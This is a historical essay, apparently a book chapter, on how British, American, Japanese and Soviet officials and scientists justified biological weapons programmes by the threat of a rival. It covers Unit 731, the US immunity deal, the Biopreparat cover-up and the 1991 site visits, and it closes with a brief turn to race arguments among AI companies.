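Biologists in Britain, Canada and the United States justified their weapons work much as the physicists did, by the fear that Germany would attack first, though they had even less evidence for it. They also had a defensive option that the physicists lacked, since vaccines, clean water and quarantine can protect people from a disease whether or not their own country has turned it into a weapon.

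### Why the Allies began

The fear had a precedent in the First World War, when German agents infected horses and cattle bound for the Allies, some of them in American ports. *Instances of Biowarfare in World War I (1914–1918)* (Nikolakakis, Michaleas and colleagues, 2024) describes an organised campaign, aimed mainly at animals so as not to break the Hague Convention of 1907. Evidence of later German work was much weaker. In 1934 the British journalist Wickham Steed published papers, supposedly from German military files, about experiments in the underground railways of London and Paris, but nobody ever proved that they were genuine. The pharmaceutical executive George Merck, who directed the early American programme, admitted in a secret report that the evidence about foreign work between the wars was based largely on rumour. In *A Report to The Secretary of War*, he nevertheless thought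 there was enough of it by 1941 to justify serious concern.

Canada's main advocate of biological weapons was Frederick Banting, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering insulin. From 1937 he warned his government that an enemy might use disease as a weapon, and when war came he wanted Canada and Britain to be able to retaliate. He also argued that a modern army depended on its workers at home, so disabling them was as useful as disabling soldiers. British officials were unenthusiastic when he visited London in the winter of 1939–40. Canada began its own work in 1940. Banting died in an air crash in February 1941, on his way back to Britain.

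Britain set up a small biology group at Porton Down, its chemical warfare station, under the bacteriologist Paul Fildes. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, correctly attributes Britain's offensive programme to fear of a German attack but dates it too early, to 1934. The programme stayed defensive until the war. In December 1941 Lord Hankey, the minister who supervised Fildes, asked Churchill for authority to prepare a means of retaliation. The government agreed on condition that nobody used it without approval from the highest level. Fildes's group produced a weapon for use against German cattle, but the German attack never came and Britain never used the weapon. The group's tests left Gruinard, a small Scottish island, closed to the public until 1990.

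American officials at first doubted that biological weapons were a serious threat. In 1933 Leon Fox, an Army doctor, had argued that modern medicine would defeat any biological attack, and scientists meeting in 1940 concluded that biological warfare was not a significant menace to the country. In the autumn of 1941 Secretary of War Stimson asked the National Academy of Sciences for a new study. Its committee, chaired by the bacteriologist Edwin Fred, reported in February 1942 that biological warfare was feasible. The committee advised the government to assume that an enemy would use "any method which appears to offer advantages to a nation at war", though it did not claim that Germany had a weapon. Frisch and Peierls had reasoned the same way about the atomic bomb.

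Stimson passed the advice on to Roosevelt on 29 April 1942. He called biological warfare "dirty business" but wrote, "I think we must be prepared." He wanted vaccines and protection for water supplies, and he did not rule out reprisals, which he compared to the Army's readiness to answer a gas attack. The committee thought the most urgent danger was rinderpest, a cattle disease, which called for a vaccine. Stimson also preferred a civilian agency, partly because the public would be less likely to suspect the War Department of planning to use biological weapons.

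Roosevelt approved, and in August 1942 Merck became director of the new War Research Service, responsible for both defence and developing a practicable means of retaliation. In December the service's advisers called in Ira Baldwin, a bacteriologist at the University of Wisconsin who had been working on penicillin and artificial rubber. According to Vogel (2021), in *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, a history of the scientists at Detrick, Baldwin's colleagues doubted that large-scale work was possible, but he confidently told them it was. Within weeks he was in charge of a new research centre, and he chose as its site the small airfield that became Camp Detrick.

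In December 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, reported signs that Germany might be preparing to use biological weapons. Merck acknowledged in his public report of January 1946 that this evidence was inconclusive. But American, British and Canadian research had already shown that such an attack was feasible, so officials expanded the programme. Like Urey in 1942, they judged what Germany might do by what their own side could do.

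The same people judged the threat and ran the response to it. Merck (1944), in *Chronology on B.W*, records that in January 1944 the Joint Chiefs of Staff formed a committee, chaired by Merck, to assess reports of enemy preparations. He had good reason to take the reports seriously, but a finding that the threat was empty would also have undermined his own programme. Groves was in a similar position with the atomic bomb, but his officers went to Europe and brought back papers that settled whether the threat was real.

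### What the Allies found in Germany

German scientists had done little offensive work. *Issues in Science and Technology* reports that they began research in the early 1930s, but that Hitler's lack of enthusiasm kept it small and it never produced a practical weapon. *Biological Warfare* (Christopher, 1997) states that Hitler reportedly issued orders against developing biological weapons. Some senior Nazis supported research anyway, though it lagged well behind other countries' work. Historians usually date the most explicit ban to 1942. The ban did not cover defensive research, and German doctors infected concentration camp prisoners to test vaccines and drugs.

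The Alsos Mission, which had read the Strasbourg physicists' letters for signs of an atomic bomb, also searched for biologists. Its most important witness was Kurt Blome, a Nazi medical official in charge of research on biological warfare. He said that Heinrich Himmler had pressed him to prepare biological attacks and that he had abandoned his laboratory as the Soviet army approached. Blome was facing prosecution, so he had good reason to present his work as unfinished and defensive. The absence of stocks or a production plant is better evidence than his testimony of how far the work had progressed.

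When the German army defeated France in 1940, it found the records of a French biological weapons programme, which France had begun because it feared Germany. German officers revived their own inquiries partly because of these records.

In his public report, Merck wrote that all the evidence so far put the Axis powers behind the Allies in biological weapons. Groves had made a similar remark in March 1945, when he said the Germans were "now behind us". Both men presented the rival's weakness as an American lead, although it also meant that the attack they feared had been much less likely than they had thought.

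The early fear of a German germ attack was still a reasonable ground for defence. Germany had used germs before, it had excellent bacteriologists, and vaccines for cattle would have been worth having anyway. The fear was a weaker reason to make weapons, because Britain and the United States could have punished a germ attack by other means, including the bombers that were already destroying German cities. Merck's claim that defence required studying attack justifies experiments, but it does not explain why the Army acquired a production plant in Indiana. According to Vogel, the plant was ready to operate but had not started production when Japan surrendered. Because the United States had no stock of biological weapons in August 1945, Chagares (2022), a student thesis, goes too far in saying that the country dropped atomic bombs instead of using a biological weapon it had developed.

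### Japan, the rival that did use them

Japan's programme was far larger than Germany's. The Army doctor Shirō Ishii ran Unit 731, which experimented on prisoners in Manchuria, and Japanese forces spread plague in the Chinese cities of Ningbo in 1940 and Changde in 1941. Allied governments had some warning. In 1939 a Japanese Army doctor tried to obtain yellow fever virus from the Rockefeller Institute in New York. In 1942 Chinese health officials gave Allied embassies a report on the attacks, but Western experts considered the Chinese evidence inconclusive.

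The biological weapons threat therefore came from Japan, which the biologists seldom mentioned, rather than from Germany, which they mentioned most. Like the physicists, they had chosen to watch the country whose science they admired.

Ishii also cited a rival's threat, telling American investigators after the war that Japan had begun its research because Soviet agents had carried out germ sabotage in Manchuria. Nobody has independently confirmed his story about captured agents, but the Soviet Union did have a biological weapons programme, so the fear was not absurd. That fear cannot explain the attacks on Chinese civilians, however, since China had no biological weapons to deter. Ishii is also said to have persuaded his superiors by arguing that a weapon banned by the Geneva Protocol must be effective.

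Other Japanese scientists gave other reasons. In a speech that several histories reproduce, Ishii told his staff that the work was the opposite of a doctor's duty and might distress them, but asked them to do it anyway for the thrill of scientific discovery and for the sake of a powerful weapon. Some of his staff later said that the prisoners had already been condemned to death. Oppenheimer and Teller also spoke of the pull of discovery, but that motive can justify little by itself, because it applied just as well to Ishii's laboratories.

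### Immunity in return for data

The War Department attached a note to Merck's 1946 report saying that Japan had made definite progress but had never been in a position to use its weapons. This was false, though the officials who wrote it may have believed it. The first American investigator reached Japan in the autumn of 1945, and the scientists he questioned hid the human experiments from him. A second investigation, from January to March 1946, led to a Detrick report that May, listed in the U.S. Army Heritage and Education Center's bibliography *Biological Warfare*.

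In January 1947 Soviet prosecutors asked to question Ishii, and the Americans learned that the Soviet Union already had testimony from captured members of his unit. The Japanese scientists wanted a guarantee against prosecution before they would tell everything they knew. That August a committee in Washington concluded that their data mattered more to national security than a war crimes trial would. No American court tried Ishii or the other leaders of Unit 731.

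Two Detrick scientists, Edwin Hill and Joseph Victor, went to Japan that autumn to collect the results. They reported that Americans could not have obtained such information in their own laboratories "because of scruples attached to human experimentation". They also noted how little the information had cost. They evidently knew what the experiments had involved, and they valued the data because their own rules forbade anyone to collect it.

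In 1942 the programme was meant to defend Americans against germ warfare by people like Ishii. By 1947 the government was shielding him and his colleagues from prosecution to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union and to keep their knowledge from it. The immunity deal was not the only cause of this change, since the Army had already decided in 1946 to keep Detrick open. But the deal shows how far the original purpose had lapsed, because a programme meant only to deter Japanese germ warfare would have gained nothing by protecting the men who had carried it out.

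In December 1949, the Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese prisoners at Khabarovsk for germ warfare. American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda. It partly was, but much of the testimony was accurate, and some of those officials had reason to know that.

### Merck, Rosebury and Baldwin

Merck wanted the work to continue in peacetime "on a sufficient scale to provide an adequate defense". He wrote that biological weapons, unlike an atomic bomb, did not require vast spending or huge plants, so many countries, large and small, could develop them, perhaps under cover of medical research. But if he was right, an American lead could not last, and American research might show poorer countries what was possible, which could have been a reason to stop the work. A review of Brian Balmer's history *Britain and Biological Warfare* concludes from the British programme that a country could commit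 huge resources to the work and still fail, so Merck may have exaggerated how easy it was.

Theodor Rosebury became the best-known critic. Before the war he taught bacteriology at Columbia University's dental school, belonged to a left-wing association of scientists, and opposed fascism. In *Peace or Pestilence*, Rosebury (1949) recalled that early in 1942 he saw no sign that anyone in the United States was taking the danger of enemy germ warfare seriously. With the immunologist Elvin Kabat and a medical student, he wrote a ninety-page analysis from published sources and sent it to the government, unaware that Fred's committee had already reported. The programme recruited Rosebury and Kabat, and Rosebury directed research on airborne infection at Detrick, where a laboratory infection nearly killed him.

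After Japan's surrender Rosebury returned to Columbia, worried that the Army was keeping Detrick going and that relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse. *Peace or Pestilence* argued that citizens could not judge the policy while official secrecy left them in "vast and very dangerous ignorance". Rosebury did not renounce his own wartime work. He wrote that it had gone ahead under pressure from intelligence reports about Germany and Japan, and that the end of the war had confirmed those reports. He was wrong about Germany because he had no access to investigators' findings and was still repeating the official version of the threat.

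In a 1963 article, *Medical Ethics and Biological Warfare*, Rosebury compared the wartime work to fighting a fire, which might mean getting dirty as well as burnt. He remembered quiet but searching discussions of ethics at Detrick, and said that most of the physicians had ended up doing mainly defensive work. He thought his colleagues had settled the question much as good men had at Los Alamos and Chicago. Rosebury was writing almost twenty years later, as a critic who had worked there himself, but his account suggests that some biologists did consider the ethics of their work, even though they left hardly any documents like the Franck Report.

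According to Vogel, Baldwin instead held that using disease to kill an enemy was morally no different from shooting or bombing him. Supporters of chemical weapons had made the same argument for decades. It is hard to answer if the only moral question is whether people die, but it ignores the risks that a disease will spread to people nobody meant to attack and that other countries will copy the weapon. Baldwin returned to Wisconsin in 1945 and advised the Pentagon and the Army for more than twenty years. He thought biological warfare was a danger the country had to prepare for, and he now had the Soviet Union in mind as the rival. The histories that Vogel cites describe the Soviet programme of those years as weak, so Baldwin and his colleagues probably overestimated this rival too.

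Balmer, whose work Vogel summarises, found that British scientists at Porton similarly used their own uncertainty to argue for funding. Since they could not know what Soviet laboratories were doing, they described the worst that Soviet scientists might achieve. Scientists can keep making this argument for as long as a rival keeps its work secret.

### From Detrick to the 1969 renunciation

The American programme lasted for twenty-four years after the war that had justified it. The U.S. Army's own history, written for Congress in the 1970s, has chapters on the programme's expansion during the Korean War, its preparations for limited war from 1959, and its adaptation to counter-insurgency during the Vietnam War. None of these phases was a response to the threat of a German or Japanese germ attack. Until 1956 the United States planned to use biological weapons only in retaliation, but a new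 policy then let the President use them first in a general war. The wartime justification had assumed that the work would stop when the threat ended and keep to its stated purpose, and it did neither.

In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, took a summer job at the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He visited Detrick and asked an officer why the United States wanted biological weapons. Meselson often recalled the officer answering that they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to give them up, because a country that already had the most expensive weapons gained nothing by teaching everyone else to make cheap ones. His argument started from the low cost of biological weapons, which Merck had reported in 1946.

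Meselson worked mostly through people in power. He joined a Pugwash group on biological weapons, which worked on ways to inspect laboratories and detect attacks. In 1967 he helped organise a petition, signed by about 5,000 scientists, asking President Johnson for a review of the policy. Rosebury disliked the Pugwash approach because he thought the problem was political and that technical remedies would distract from it. He spoke to churches, peace groups and students instead, and supplied material to the journalist Seymour Hersh, whose 1968 book on chemical and biological weapons reached a wide audience. Quakers had already kept a year-long vigil at the gates of Detrick in 1959–60.

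Protests against the Vietnam War and the death of thousands of sheep near an Army test site in Utah in 1968 drew public attention to biological weapons. A chemical weapon had killed the sheep, but few people distinguished between chemical and biological weapons. In 1969 the Nixon administration began the first high-level review of the biological programme in about twenty years. Meselson knew Henry Kissinger, the President's national security adviser, from Harvard, and sent him a paper on the policy. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, also wanted to end the offensive work, but the military chiefs wanted to keep it.

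On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons, saying that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". Soviet leaders thought the announcement was a trick. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying in private that the United States would never use the germs, and that if anyone used them against it, "we'll nuke 'em". The remark contradicted the premise, accepted by Stimson and Hankey, that a country needed biological weapons to answer a biological attack, since it could retaliate by other means. Britain and the United States also had other means of retaliation in 1942, though not nuclear ones.

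Vogel concludes that the scientists who lobbied officials and those who stirred up public opposition were both instrumental in the decision. Meselson's paper was well timed, but it reached a government that already doubted the weapon's military value and wanted to calm public criticism. The Defense Secretary's support probably mattered more than any scientist's. Meselson's most distinctive contribution was an argument that a hawkish administration could accept, because it rested on American interests and did not require officials to trust the Soviet Union.

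### Why biologists left a thinner record

Physicists argued in public about the bomb for decades, in memoirs, hearings and journals, but biologists published very little debate about biological weapons. Historians offer several explanations for the difference.

Vogel emphasises what the government disclosed. Smyth's book-length account of the atomic project gave physicists facts they could legally discuss. The public version of Merck's report was a few pages long, and the War Department soon withdrew it and imposed silence on the subject until 1949. Rosebury had to footnote every claim in *Peace or Pestilence* to an open source to prove that he had not taken it from his wartime work. Time's *Germs for World War III?* compared his earlier book, *Experimental Air-Borne Infection*, to the Smyth report, but Rosebury's book was a technical monograph for specialists. In 1950 a United Nations official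 hired Rosebury to list the papers that biological warfare laboratories had already published, but American objections ended the project within weeks.

Secrecy cannot fully explain the biologists' silence, because the Army had also kept Szilard's petition secret and physicists still talked. Vogel finds that some biologists enforced the silence themselves. When Rosebury and Kabat published their 1942 analysis in 1947, one colleague complained of "too much loose talk and speculation", and a Harvard bacteriologist lobbied Columbia to dismiss them. Supporters of Detrick, who held leading posts in the bacteriologists' professional society, also feared that public debate would lead Congress to restrict microbiology as the Atomic Energy Act had restricted nuclear physics. Their letters are good evidence because they were writing to one another, not for the public.

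Balmer (2002), in *Killing 'Without the Distressing Preliminaries'*, finds that British scientists defended their work mainly to others inside the secret programme. They said that their weapons were humane, that the research resembled ordinary medical research, and that its purpose was defensive. Arguments among people who already agreed would leave few public traces. Balmer warns that few records survive, so this may describe a handful of senior advisers better than the rest of the staff. The comparison with medical research had some truth in it, since a biologist who had studied immunity at Detrick could return to a hospital or university and think of the work as medicine, whereas few people at Los Alamos could think of a bomb that way.

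The historian John van Courtland Moon's work on American wartime planning, including an essay subtitled *The Dilemmas of Policy*, suggests another reason. A small circle of officials wanted to be able to retaliate but never had to decide whether to do so. The Allies carried out no biological attack comparable to Hiroshima, so their biologists never had to explain one. This probably explains much of the difference between the biologists and the physicists, since most of the physicists' public soul-searching began in August 1945.

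Japan attacked people with biological weapons, and the immunity deal kept those attacks out of the courts. In *Hidden Atrocities* (2017), the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin shows how American intelligence officers kept the evidence from prosecutors at the Tokyo war crimes trial. By contrast, the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors, including Blome, produced a public record and a code of medical ethics. No American court cross-examined the Japanese scientists about their reasons for building the weapons, and American biologists did not have to read such testimony or ask why their government wanted the Japanese results.

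The career of the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggests that politics kept scientists quiet as much as secrecy did. In 1949 he doubted that outsiders could write a useful report on biological warfare, because the military "held the ace" of secret knowledge. By 1966 he was criticising the weapons in a newspaper column, still without access to the secret results. The information available to him had changed much less than the risk of speaking out. He had won a Nobel Prize, and the anti-communist campaigns that helped to silence Rosebury in the early 1950s were over.

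## Site visits and defectors: the Soviet biological weapons programme

Soviet leaders thought Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. Over the next two decades they built the largest biological weapons programme in history, while their security officers told the scientists that the Americans had secretly kept one too. In December 1991 a few of those scientists toured the American sites. Samuel Goudsmit had inspected German laboratories after Allied troops captured them, but the Soviet visitors, who knew a good deal about concealment, were guests of a government that could have hidden things from them.

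### A treaty without inspectors

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, governments promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. They may still work with germs for vaccines and other protective or peaceful purposes. Britain proposed the treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then settled the final text with the United States. The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, by the arms-control researcher Milton Leitenberg, explains that the two governments dropped on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

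Leitenberg writes that the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Convention was signed. Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The scientist Ken Alibek, who later helped run the programme, dates the founding decree to 1973. They may be describing successive steps, but on any of these dates the Soviet Union was already breaking the Convention when it came into force.

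Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an agency that looked like a civilian drug company but answered to the army. The cover was partly true, since Biopreparat also made vaccines and antibiotics for Soviet hospitals. Alibek estimates that more than 60,000 people worked on biological weapons in the late 1980s, about half of them in Biopreparat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) puts the total at 65,000.

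If Soviet leaders feared a hidden American programme, they had good reason to want inspectors in American laboratories, yet they accepted the Convention, which did not provide for inspections. This is only modest evidence against a sincere fear, because the United States accepted the same text and Soviet negotiators also resisted foreign inspectors in nuclear talks. It does suggest that Soviet leaders cared more about keeping foreigners out of their own laboratories than about getting into American ones.

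Signing the Convention also undermined the remedy premise. Frisch and Peierls wanted Hitler to know about the bomb, since a weapon deters only people who have heard of it. After 1972 the Soviet Union could not admit to having biological weapons, so it could not use them as a deterrent, which Zilinskas counts among the disadvantages of secrecy. It already had thousands of nuclear weapons for deterrence.

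### What the KGB told the scientists

Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov in Kazakhstan, was finishing his training as an army doctor when a Biopreparat recruiter interviewed him in 1975. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), a KGB officer at his first post told him that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty against biological weapons, but added that "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek said he believed this too. The conversation took five minutes, and he says that no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

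The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed for their history had all attended such briefings, and some had thought them a crude appeal to patriotic duty. There was public evidence against the claim, since American and foreign journalists had watched the destruction of the American stocks. But Soviet scientists could not easily check it, because they got their news mainly from the state press and their secret information from the intelligence services.

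Soviet officials got an early look at former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, when the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a party of four around them. The Americans were handing the laboratories over to cancer research, but the conversion had hardly begun, so the buildings looked much as the Army had left them. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

Being told of an American threat did not settle all the trainees' doubts. One of Alibek's fellow trainees protested, "Kan, we're doctors!" Alibek asked his father, a wounded veteran, to write to the defence minister and request a transfer. The minister replied that the country could not spare him. Alibek felt trapped at first, then flattered, and he had discovered that he loved laboratory work. Nobody in his group left the programme. By his own account, he considered the work permissible because of the story about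 the Americans, but he stayed for the interest, the rank and the pride of belonging to a secret club. Teller and Weisskopf had given similar reasons for working at Los Alamos.

Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who also worked in Biopreparat but stayed in Russia, published a memoir, *Biowarrior*, in 2003. According to Zilinskas, Domaradskij wrote that the older programme was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. Some officers thought that a country with nuclear weapons did not need biological ones. Domaradskij called General Yefim Smirnov, the army doctor who directed the programme for decades, "our apologist for biological warfare". His account suggests that the programme's supporters had to fight for its survival inside the Soviet military, and that a frightening story about the Americans would have helped them.

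### Vladimir Pasechnik leaves

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, went to France to look at laboratory equipment and from there defected to Britain. He was the first Biopreparat scientist to defect. Zilinskas gives the month as March, but Alibek, who had approved the trip, remembers learning of the defection on the eve of a conference in late October, so October is more likely.

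Pasechnik gave the British and American governments an insider's account of a programme they had suspected for years. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, but he denied that it existed. Alibek describes how officials prepared for inspectors by inventing blueprints for a defensive laboratory and giving staff scripted answers to memorise. Soviet documents broadly support his story. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes internal papers in which the country's top leaders debated the cover-up.

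Pasechnik's defection also led Alibek to question what the KGB had told him. A KGB colleague told him that Vladimir Kryuchkov, the agency's chairman, had recommended closing the production lines, partly because this would oblige the Americans to open their own sites. Alibek agreed because he thought the Soviet Union could keep its research and restart production within months, not out of conscience.

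In the spring of 1990 Alibek asked two generals, one from the KGB and one from the GRU, the army's intelligence service, for everything they knew about current American work. A few weeks later they reported only an animal quarantine station off New York and a site in Illinois that the Americans had abandoned in the 1950s. He had read about both long before. He wondered briefly whether they were withholding something, but the KGB's chairman wanted to shut the Soviet programme down and would have welcomed any evidence of American weapons to bargain with. Alibek was shaken, but still found it "impossible to believe" that the United States had no programme.

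### The visits of 1991

The three governments agreed in 1990 to visit one another's sites. In January 1991 Alibek hosted the first two stops of an American and British tour of four Biopreparat institutes, with instructions to waste time. The bus driver drove slowly, a director talked for most of a morning, and the visitors sat through a large lunch with plenty to drink. One member of the Western team told PBS that they had come to see what was in the buildings and to judge what the work was for. They went home convinced that the Soviet Union had a large offensive programme.

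Alibek joined the return visit that December. The thirteen Soviet delegates included scientists, army officers, diplomats and at least one intelligence officer. Before they left Moscow, a GRU officer showed them satellite photographs of suspicious buildings at the four sites on their list. General Yury Kalinin, who ran Biopreparat, told one of the scientists to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons". Alibek heard this from the scientist, not from Kalinin, but it is consistent with what Kalinin did with the delegation's report.

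At Fort Detrick, in Maryland, the delegates insisted on seeing a round building that the GRU had identified as a test chamber. It held a pile of grey powder, which a colonel tasted and found to be road salt. Another officer climbed on a laboratory bench and began pulling tiles from the ceiling. Alibek was more struck that the Americans had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in the Soviet Union.

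At Dugway Proving Ground, in Utah, the layout worried him because it resembled one of his own weapons plants. But there were no animals, the doors were rusty, and a dozen technicians worked in buildings made for many more. At Pine Bluff, in Arkansas, he picked up a dusty notebook whose last entries dated from 1973. Scientists there were studying how to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, and the Soviet scientists questioned them for hours. An officer stopped the bus to climb a water tower and confirm that it was one. The last stop was a vaccine institute in Pennsylvania with no military past.

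By the time he left Arkansas, Alibek was convinced that the Americans had given up biological weapons. Lev Sandakchiev, who directed the Siberian institute Vector, had already said at Dugway, "They're doing nothing here." The colonel leading the military group called the whole trip "eyewash". He took an empty building as proof of good concealment, so no visit could change his mind. The Americans who suspected that harmless German papers were a deception had reasoned similarly.

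### The report and Alibek's departure

The delegation wrote ten pages on what it had seen. Kalinin and one of the delegates then attached a summary claiming that the visit proved the Americans still had a weapons programme. The army's biological directorate sent the Kremlin a further recommendation that Soviet offensive research continue. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and evidence from the programme's own scientists indicated that there was no American weapons programme left to counter.

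Alibek left the army on 13 January 1992 and resigned from Biopreparat after the summary went in. Kalinin called him a traitor. The visit was one reason he left, but he had also wanted to leave Kalinin's staff since 1990, and as a Kazakh he now lived in a foreign country. He worked for a Kazakh bank in Moscow and found that someone was listening to his telephone. Later that year he fled with his family to the United States, where he told the government what he knew.

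Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944 when he learned that Germany had no bomb. Alibek's case is less clear. For almost two years before he resigned, he suspected that the threat was exaggerated, and in that time he helped deceive Western inspectors.

### Belief, interest and cover

There are three main explanations for why the Soviet Union kept building these weapons: its leaders sincerely believed the United States had a programme, the people running the work had a stake in it, or officials used the American threat to cover a decision they had made for other reasons.

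Some of the belief was certainly sincere. Until 1969 the American programme was real, and Alibek later found so many parallels between the two countries' research that he suspected a Soviet spy had been inside it. After 1969 Soviet planners read American publications as if they were Soviet. In 1970 an American army journal ran an article about hypothetical weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would normally have meant that the government approved of the idea. Planners preparing to break the Convention themselves would also have found it natural to expect the Americans to cheat.

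The evidence for self-interest is more direct. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for modern genetics, which Trofim Lysenko had crippled for a generation with Stalin's support. Someone remembered Ovchinnikov saying that nobody would fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas cannot confirm the quotation, but several former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov cared little for the weapons themselves. Smirnov needed a reason to save his programme from sceptical generals. The GRU, according to Zilinskas, routinely exaggerated American strength to win money for projects that generals favoured. Money was still plentiful in 1990, when a budget official complained to Alibek that he had 300 million roubles left to give Biopreparat and no projects to spend it on.

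The argument that the American threat was a cover story rests partly on Soviet military plans that did not depend on an American biological programme. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked the scientists how the Soviet Union meant to use the weapons, many said against China, whose huge population worried Soviet generals after the border fighting of 1969. Others thought they were for attacking the survivors of a nuclear war. Alibek came to believe that the most senior officials had always known the United States had no serious programme, and had kept the story alive to give the staff a sense of urgency.

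The three explanations fit different people. Most of the laboratory staff probably believed the story, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov gained from it, and the leaders had military reasons that did not depend on it. What the leaders believed remains unknown, because the Russian government still keeps the documents secret and the scientists who have talked were too junior to attend the meetings where the decisions were made. Zilinskas therefore has to infer the leaders' reasons from surrounding events, and some of his inferences are shaky. For example, he cites a 1977 article by two retired Soviet generals among the things that would have alarmed Smirnov, but the programme was already several years old by then.

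### An American deception

The United States may have helped convince the Soviet Union that the Americans were cheating. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how the Americans used Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer who secretly worked for them, and others to send Moscow false reports that the United States still had a hidden biological programme. Soviet leaders intensified their own work in January 1973, at about the time such reports were arriving. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call the deception "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports their suggestion that the false stories may have led to the expansion of one Soviet programme.

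The deception probably did not start the expansion, which the Central Committee had approved by the end of 1971. Garthoff also found an archive reference to a decree of August 1967 that called for Soviet preparations to match the American ones, though he never obtained the decree. The American threat was real in 1967, so Soviet leaders did not need false reports to believe in it. The deception more plausibly helps explain why they ignored the American renunciation and sped up work they had already begun.

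Polyakov's reports explain the later years poorly. The KGB arrested him in 1986, and the Soviet government executed him in 1988. Anyone who had relied on his reports then had good reason to doubt them, yet Alibek says the programme was at its largest in those years.

Even so, the deception made the Soviet belief more reasonable for any analyst who trusted a well-placed source. The case also resembles the hydrogen bomb race, in which each country's work gave the other a reason to continue, except that here the American work did not exist. *Are you really in a race?* counts the Soviet programme among races that were based on a mistake.

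### What visits and defectors can establish

A visit can settle whether a building is a weapons plant on the day of the visit, and witnesses from both countries can check each other's accounts. Visits are much better at proving that a programme exists than that it does not. Alibek admitted that the Americans might have had secret sites elsewhere, although his government had chosen the four it most suspected. The visit was weaker evidence against a small programme than against one on the Soviet scale, which would have needed large plants and thousands of staff that are hard to hide.

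Visitors also have to judge what the work is for. In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk pointed out that only intent separates offensive from defensive research, and a Pentagon official answered that a better distinction would be extremely difficult to draw. The visitors could also learn little from how smoothly their hosts answered questions, because honest hosts prepare too. Alibek later discovered that the staff at Fort Detrick had rehearsed for the Soviet visit, with some playing suspicious Russians. Rust, dust and empty rooms were better evidence, because they would have been harder to stage at several large sites.

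Alibek and his colleagues were unusually good judges because they had spent years disguising such places. Sandakchiev reached the same conclusion, and the public destruction of the American stocks supports it. But most of what outsiders know about the delegation's arguments and the altered summary comes from Alibek's memoir, so witnesses are still needed even when there is a site visit.

Alibek's account of the programme's size and purpose is well supported. Pasechnik had described much of it independently, Soviet documents confirm the cover-up, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the programme had existed. Alibek also tells stories that reflect badly on him, including one about a meeting where he helped plan an attack on American cities and gave no thought to the people who would die.

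Alibek is less reliable on events he did not witness. He suggests that the Soviet army may have infected German troops during the Second World War, but he heard this from an old officer and could not check it. He also makes small mistakes, such as dating the start of the Western visit to Monday 15 January 1991, which was a Tuesday. Nobody can check most of his accounts of private conversations with Kalinin, and these accounts usually favour him.

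Alibek also had reasons to please his new country. He needed its protection, and he later worked at a biotechnology firm in Virginia with Charles Bailey, one of his hosts at Fort Detrick. The Los Angeles Times (2007) headed its profile of him "Selling the threat of bioterrorism". His warnings about future attacks helped his career, which is a good reason to doubt them. His incentives cast less doubt on his claim that the United States had no weapons programme, since he had told colleagues the same thing in Moscow, where it could only harm him.

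### Russia's account since 1992

In January 1992 Yeltsin acknowledged "a lag in implementing" the Convention, and later that year he said publicly that the Soviet Union had broken it. He banned offensive work in April. In September, Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its biological sites, but the defence ministry never opened its own institutes. After Vladimir Putin took power at the end of 1999, the government withdrew the admission, and it has since maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

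Russian officials have also gone back to accusing the United States over biological weapons. Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), called every Soviet accusation from 1949 onwards that the Americans had used such weapons a fabrication. *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era* describes a pause from 1988 to 1995, after which senior military officers began repeating the old claims. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021) includes a 2003 claim by a member of Russia's medical academy that the SARS virus was man-made. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories there. That November the Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation.

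The US State Department judged in 2022 that Russia still had an offensive programme, but no foreign inspector has been inside the country's closed military institutes. Zilinskas was more cautious in 2016, writing that nobody outside could know what the institutes were doing. He thought there was cause for concern, partly because Putin had written in 2012 about future weapons based on "genetic" principles.

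## What AI researchers say about racing, and what is known of their rivals

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from artificial intelligence alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies kept building AI. One reason their leaders give is the race justification, a form of the rival-threat justification in which the rival is a foreign state, usually China, or a less careful company.

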